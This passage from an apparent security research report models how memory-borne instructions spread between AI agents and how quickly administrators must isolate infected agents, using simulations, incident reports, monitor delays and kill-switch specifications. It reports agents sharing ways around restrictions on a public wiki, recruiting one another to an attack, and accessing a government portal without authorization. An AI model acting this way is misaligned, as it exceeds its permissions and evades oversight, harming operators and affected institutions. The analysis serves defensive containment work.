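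The delay may be shorter for agents that customers use than it was in this incident, because OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In its later tests, its products' standard instructions and software reduced attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold in some cases. A second model that checks risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. They also provide little evidence about an assistant with a poisoned memory, which could spread its instruction through ordinary reports without doing anything that looks like a break-in.

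### Other incidents, and outbreaks through memory

In another case, the people affected took much longer to find out. An AI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal without authorization on 18 June 2026. The access was discovered in August, six to eleven weeks later, but the government did not hear about it until 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. Until then, the government could not have used the discovery to check its own systems.

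Agent activity can also go unrecognised when it is public. Wu and colleagues describe about 18,000 posts on DSEWiki, a public wiki, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The count comes from a reconstruction of the wiki's revision history. The agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. A reader who came across a few of the posts might not have realised how many agents were involved.

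None of these incidents involved poisoned memories spreading between agents, and in the OpenAI incident nobody had planted an instruction that copied itself. Many of the OpenAI agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with solvable tasks had much less reason to seek help. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

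Messages did recruit agents to the attack, however. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it quickly, and OpenAI lists agents adopting other agents' goals among the causes of the incident. This resembles the spread of an instruction, but it does not give an infection rate. Wu and colleagues point out that agents could have found a shared board independently or through something common to their tasks, and that the reported incidents do not establish a complete chain from one deviating agent to many.

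No public record appears to give a detection time for an outbreak that spread through the memories of deployed agents. The outbreaks described earlier all took place in simulations or controlled tests, where the researchers knew when the first infection happened because they had caused it. The absence of reports is only weak evidence that no such outbreak has occurred outside the laboratory, because agents with persistent memory are new and an undetected outbreak would leave no report. If these infections stayed hidden as long as the espionage cases in Mandiant's data, half of those that began on 1 June 2026 would still be undiscovered on 1 October.

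## How soon an infected agent would have to be isolated

If the experiments with language-model agents are a fair guide, administrators would have to isolate an infected agent around when it finishes its next task. That is a minute away for some agents and a working day for others. All the deadlines below are calculated from the studies' measurements.

### Ten to sixteen steps

With perfect detection and isolation, an outbreak dies out if less than 1/R of an infected agent's transmission happens before the agent is isolated. In the 30-agent settings of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents infected early had an R of 1.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 2.1 with Kimi-K2.6, and the other two models fell in between. Isolation would therefore have to happen before 76% of transmission with GPT-5.6 Luna and before 47% with Kimi-K2.6. A quarter of the generation intervals (the time from an agent's infection to its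 infecting another agent) were at most 7 steps, half were at most 10 and three quarters were at most 16. Administrators would therefore have about 16 steps to isolate an infected agent with GPT-5.6 Luna and just under 10 with Kimi-K2.6.

The runs ended after 51 to 55 steps, so the longest intervals are missing from these figures, but the deadline depends on how many others an agent has infected by a given step, and later infections do not change that number. The shortage of clean agents is a bigger problem because it reduces early infections too. For all four models together, the early R of 1.7 implies a deadline of about 12 steps. The R0 of 2.3 estimated earlier from the final size would shorten it to about 9.

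### Files left in circulation

These deadlines assume that administrators also withdraw every infected file the agent has written. A file typically took about three steps to reach the next agent it infected, so disconnecting the agent at step 10 but leaving its files in place prevents only infections from about step 13 onward. With Kimi-K2.6, R would then be about 1.3, and a large outbreak could still reach about 45% of a randomly mixing network. To bring R down to 1 without withdrawing the files, administrators would have to disconnect the agent about three steps sooner, after 7 steps instead of 10, or 13 instead of 16.

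Even that would not work against the most widely read files, such as the one that infected 14 agents over 41 steps. The deadline therefore applies to withdrawing the last infected file as well as to isolating the agent. Administrators could save time by withdrawing everything the agent has written since it was infected and checking the files afterwards. If they don't know when the infection began, they may have to withdraw much more.

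### Group messages

An infected agent has to be isolated sooner if it sends messages to several others at once. *AgentWorm* assumes that each agent has five contacts per cycle, and projects that an infected agent would infect 4.2 others per cycle with the most susceptible model and 2.0 with the most resistant. At those rates, it would infect one other agent, on average, in about a quarter of a cycle with the first model and half a cycle with the second.

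If an agent running the most susceptible model contacts the others one at a time, administrators would have to isolate it before its second contact to keep R below 1 (R is 0.84 with one contact and 1.68 with two). In a group channel, a single message can reach all five other agents, so administrators would in effect have to isolate the agent before its first message. In the one example with recorded times, the first message came 90 seconds after the infection.

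### Steps in clock time

A step in the simulations has no fixed length, but each of the 30 assistants had a task about once every 9.5 steps. The deadlines for isolating an infected assistant with file sharing are therefore about 1.0 tasks for Kimi-K2.6 and 1.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The table converts the deadlines for three kinds of deployment. The group-message deadlines are for an agent that contacts five others each time it acts and can become infected at any moment between two actions. A working day here is eight hours.

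| | Agents that act every minute | Every ten minutes | Once a working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files, Kimi-K2.6 | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 working day |
| Shared files, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.7 working days |
| Group messages, most susceptible model | 14 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 2 hours |
| Group messages, most resistant model | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 4 hours |

Agents that act every minute would need automatic isolation, because nobody can read and judge an alert that quickly. Agents that act every ten minutes would need it too. OpenAI's targets after the Hugging Face incident allow up to an hour between a monitor's warning and a pause, enough time for such an agent to complete six more tasks.

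Human review could work for agents that act once a working day, if the alarm comes promptly. OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping agents on 19 July. That would leave two and a half hours for detection under the strictest file-sharing deadline, but it would be too slow for group messages even with instant detection. Hugging Face's delay of two and a half days would miss every deadline in the table if it fell midweek. The actual delay fell over a weekend and included less than one working day, so an office assistant that was idle until Monday might not have spread the infection.

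Mandiant's median dwell time is 14 days, or ten working days, which is about six times the longest deadline in the table. An infection as hard to notice as a typical intruder would therefore spread even among agents that act once a day.

Automatic isolation also depends on a fast detector. In the earlier example, the monitor had to observe at least nine of an agent's actions before it could raise an alarm, so it could meet a deadline of one task only if the task contained about nine actions or more. Slowing the agent down would not help, because the monitor would also receive its evidence more slowly.

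Checking each memory as it is stored avoids this delay. For agents that act once a day, a nightly search of every memory could also be enough, because it would run between the task that infected the agent and the next one. Both methods have to recognise the instruction, which is harder to guarantee than speed.

### How far the deadlines move

Missing a fifth of infected agents would shorten the two file-sharing deadlines, one from just under 10 steps to about 8 and the other from 16 to about 15. The effect looks small because the runs were short. In a real office, a missed agent might keep infecting others for months. If each missed agent eventually infected ten others, missing one in 20 would shorten the deadline with Kimi-K2.6 to about 7 steps. Missing one in ten would leave no workable deadline, because the missed agents alone would keep R at 1.

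The isolation deadline for Kimi-K2.6 was just under 10 steps, but it would have been about 15 without the one agent that infected 19 others. To keep that agent from infecting more than one other, administrators would have had to isolate it before about 5% of its transmission had occurred, which probably means before it wrote anything.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* measures how unevenly agents spread infection with a dispersion parameter, k, which is small when a few agents cause most of the infections. It was 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for SARS and COVID-19. For GPT-5.6 Luna it was over 1,000, which means the number of others each agent infected varied no more than expected by chance. A single isolation deadline for every agent therefore makes more sense with GPT-5.6 Luna than with Kimi-K2.6.

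Isolating a minority of agents very late can again keep R above 1, even if the rest are isolated early. If administrators isolate 60% of infected agents after 7 steps and the other 40% only when nearly all their transmission is over, R with Kimi-K2.6 is about 1.2. To keep R below 1, at most about 30% of agents could be isolated that late. A smaller spread in delays does not raise R in this case. If half of the agents were isolated after 7 steps and half after 16, R would be 1.06, slightly lower than the 1.2 expected if all were isolated after the average delay of 11.5 steps.

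Measuring each team separately can give a deadline for isolation that is too late. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives an invented example with two classes of agents. Each class would have a reproduction number below 1 by itself, but infections between the classes raise the overall value to 1.092. Similarly, if each infected agent infects an average of 0.8 others in its own team and 0.3 in another, the total is 1.1. In Matsuoka's example, isolation and limits on what persists in the agents lower the overall value to 0.381.

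Dangerous instructions may leave somewhat more time than these deadlines suggest. Most of the attacker's goals in the main file-sharing experiments were preferences or false beliefs. When the researchers reran the 36 small settings with security-critical goals, such as bypassing a security control, the share of infected agents fell from 47% to 32% with Kimi-K2.6 and from 38% to 27% with GPT-5.6 Luna. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro it fell only from 98% to 91%. The researchers did not calculate R for these runs, so the effect on the deadline is unknown.

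### Ways to gain time

The next table starts from the stricter file-sharing deadline, for Kimi-K2.6, and shows how four measures would change it.

| Measure | Agents that act every minute | Every ten minutes | Once a working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 working day |
| Give each agent half as many tasks per hour | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 working days |
| Halve the number of agents that read each file | Over 1.7 minutes | Over 17 minutes | Over 1.7 working days |
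| Stop the most prolific agent before it writes anything | 1.6 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.6 working days |
| Hold each new file for 30 minutes | 31 minutes | 40 minutes | 1 working day and 30 minutes |

Holding files helps fast agents most because it adds the same half hour whatever their pace. It would also make them much less useful if they depend on each other's work, since an agent that could have replied in a minute would have to wait half an hour. The hold only helps if somebody or something finds the infection before the file is released.

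Administrators could hold new memories instead of shared files, which would delay the infection without delaying the user's documents. But an agent might need what it had just learned for its next task, and the infected file would remain available to others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore recommends screening both memories and shared files.

Halving the number of readers is more effective than halving the pace of work. It lowers R from 2.1 to 1.06, so isolation has to prevent only 6% of the remaining transmission. Some connections can be removed without any loss, because nobody intended agents to use them. Wu and colleagues passed messages between supposedly separate containers in one evaluation system. They also tested Harbor, which gives each project its own network, and an attempt to read directly from one project to another failed.

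Watching the most widely read agents could help a great deal if administrators pick the right ones. In the large file-sharing runs, the most prolific fifth of infected agents caused 69% of transmissions. Preventing all of these would lower the early R for the four models together from 1.7 to about 0.5. Administrators can't know in advance exactly which agents will spread the infection most, but preventing about 58% of that fifth's transmissions would be enough to bring R down to 1. Screening widely shared files first applies the same idea, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests it as a way to cover much of the spread with fewer resources.

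A network-wide halt allows more time because its deadline is measured from the first infection in the network. In *AgentWorm*'s projection for 40,000 agents running the most susceptible model, the number infected grows about fivefold per cycle. An outbreak starting from one agent would reach 1% of the network after about 3.6 cycles, which is 15 times the deadline for isolating agents individually. If agents send one group message per cycle, administrators would have 3.6 minutes for agents that act every minute, 36 minutes for those that act every ten minutes and 3.6 working days for those that act daily. Hugging Face's response would have been fast enough to meet the deadline for the daily agents.

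As with filters against worms, the advantage is smaller in a small network. The 30-agent runs started with three poisoned files. By step 20, when each agent had been given about two tasks, 28% of agents were infected in the runs using GPT-5.6 Luna and 36% to 43% in those using the other models. A halt at that point would have prevented many infections but left many agents to clean.

A halt also stops everybody's work, so a false alarm is disruptive. Administrators have to clean both agents and files before they restart the network, and Matsuoka warns that restoring a backup can bring back a dormant instruction. A halt can still help when a popular add-on or shared memory infects many agents at once, because there may be no chain of infections that isolating individual agents could interrupt.

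### Published containment targets

No published standard appears to set a maximum time from an agent's infection to its isolation. The closest is AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft specification from a private company. It requires a kill switch to take effect throughout a deployment within 60 seconds of the command.

Sixty seconds is short enough for agents that act every ten minutes or once a day, as long as detection is also fast. For agents that act every minute, it uses up the entire stricter file-sharing deadline, leaving no time for detection. The switch also does not undo completed actions, so an infected file written before the command would stay in circulation.

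The kill switch in the AEGIS draft also withdraws any authority the stopped agent has passed on to others. This would contain an infection only if it had spread to the same agents that received the authority. Ben's assistant in the office example picked up the instruction from a report and has its own permissions, so stopping Ana's assistant would not affect it. A second mode stops every agent that acts for a particular person or organisation. If all the assistants in the office acted for one company, this mode could stop the whole network. The draft leaves revocation across several organisations to a later version.

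Developers' documents suggest that some systems could not meet such a limit without extra preparation. Okta, which manages access to software, states that its product for AI agents has no automatic kill switch. An administrator has to disable three components by hand, and the agent's existing access tokens still work until they expire or somebody revokes them. A token with an hour left could add an hour to the isolation delay. Identities AI similarly states in its documentation that a revocation list takes effect within seconds, but a short-lived credential remains valid until it expires.

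Cutting off many agents at once is a separate difficulty. An existing revocation mechanism handles only one token at a time, according to a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft proposes a way to revoke access for a batch of agents and the agents that depend on them. In a large outbreak, an administrator who had to disable agents individually could fall further behind with each generation of infections.

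Advice for security teams assumes a slower pace. *When an AI agent causes harm*, a guide from the vendor Roval AI, allows "minutes to hours" for isolating an agent in a serious incident. For less serious misbehaviour, it recommends keeping the agent running in a restricted mode while the team assesses the problem. That could be a mistake with an infected agent, which may seem harmless while it writes infected files. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), also from a vendor, allows minutes for the containment steps but warns that deciding what kind of incident it is takes longer. After the OpenAI alert of 27 June, for example, staff found the right agents but let them continue.

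### The simulated schedule

The main objection to these deadlines is that the file-sharing intervals largely reflect the simulation's schedule. Measuring the deadline in tasks avoids the arbitrary length of a step, but the simulation still determines the mix of tasks. An office assistant that reads 20 files for every one it shares might take 20 tasks to infect anyone. Another that summarises each document for the whole department as soon as it arrives might infect others almost immediately.

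The R values come from the same timetable. In a run, only about 3.6 other agents read an average agent's files. If a company's reports routinely went to a hundred assistants, R could be much higher and the deadline much shorter than one task. *AgentWorm*'s five contacts per cycle are also an assumption. It agrees with the file-sharing result that isolation must come very early, but that agreement is not independent confirmation from real use.

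Whatever the schedule, less than 1/R of transmission must happen before isolation, and infected files must be withdrawn. A company could replace the simulated intervals with its own by measuring from ordinary file records how long an assistant takes, after opening one file, to write another that a colleague's assistant opens. This would show how quickly an infection could travel, but not how often reading a file leads to infection.

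The case for automatic isolation is strongest for agents that act every minute. An hour of human review would be fast enough for such agents only if infections took 35 to 60 times as many tasks to spread as in the file-sharing simulations. For agents that act every ten minutes, about four to six times as many would be enough, which is quite possible if they seldom write files that others read. Human review might then be sufficient for some of them, but only if the monitor raised the alarm almost immediately.
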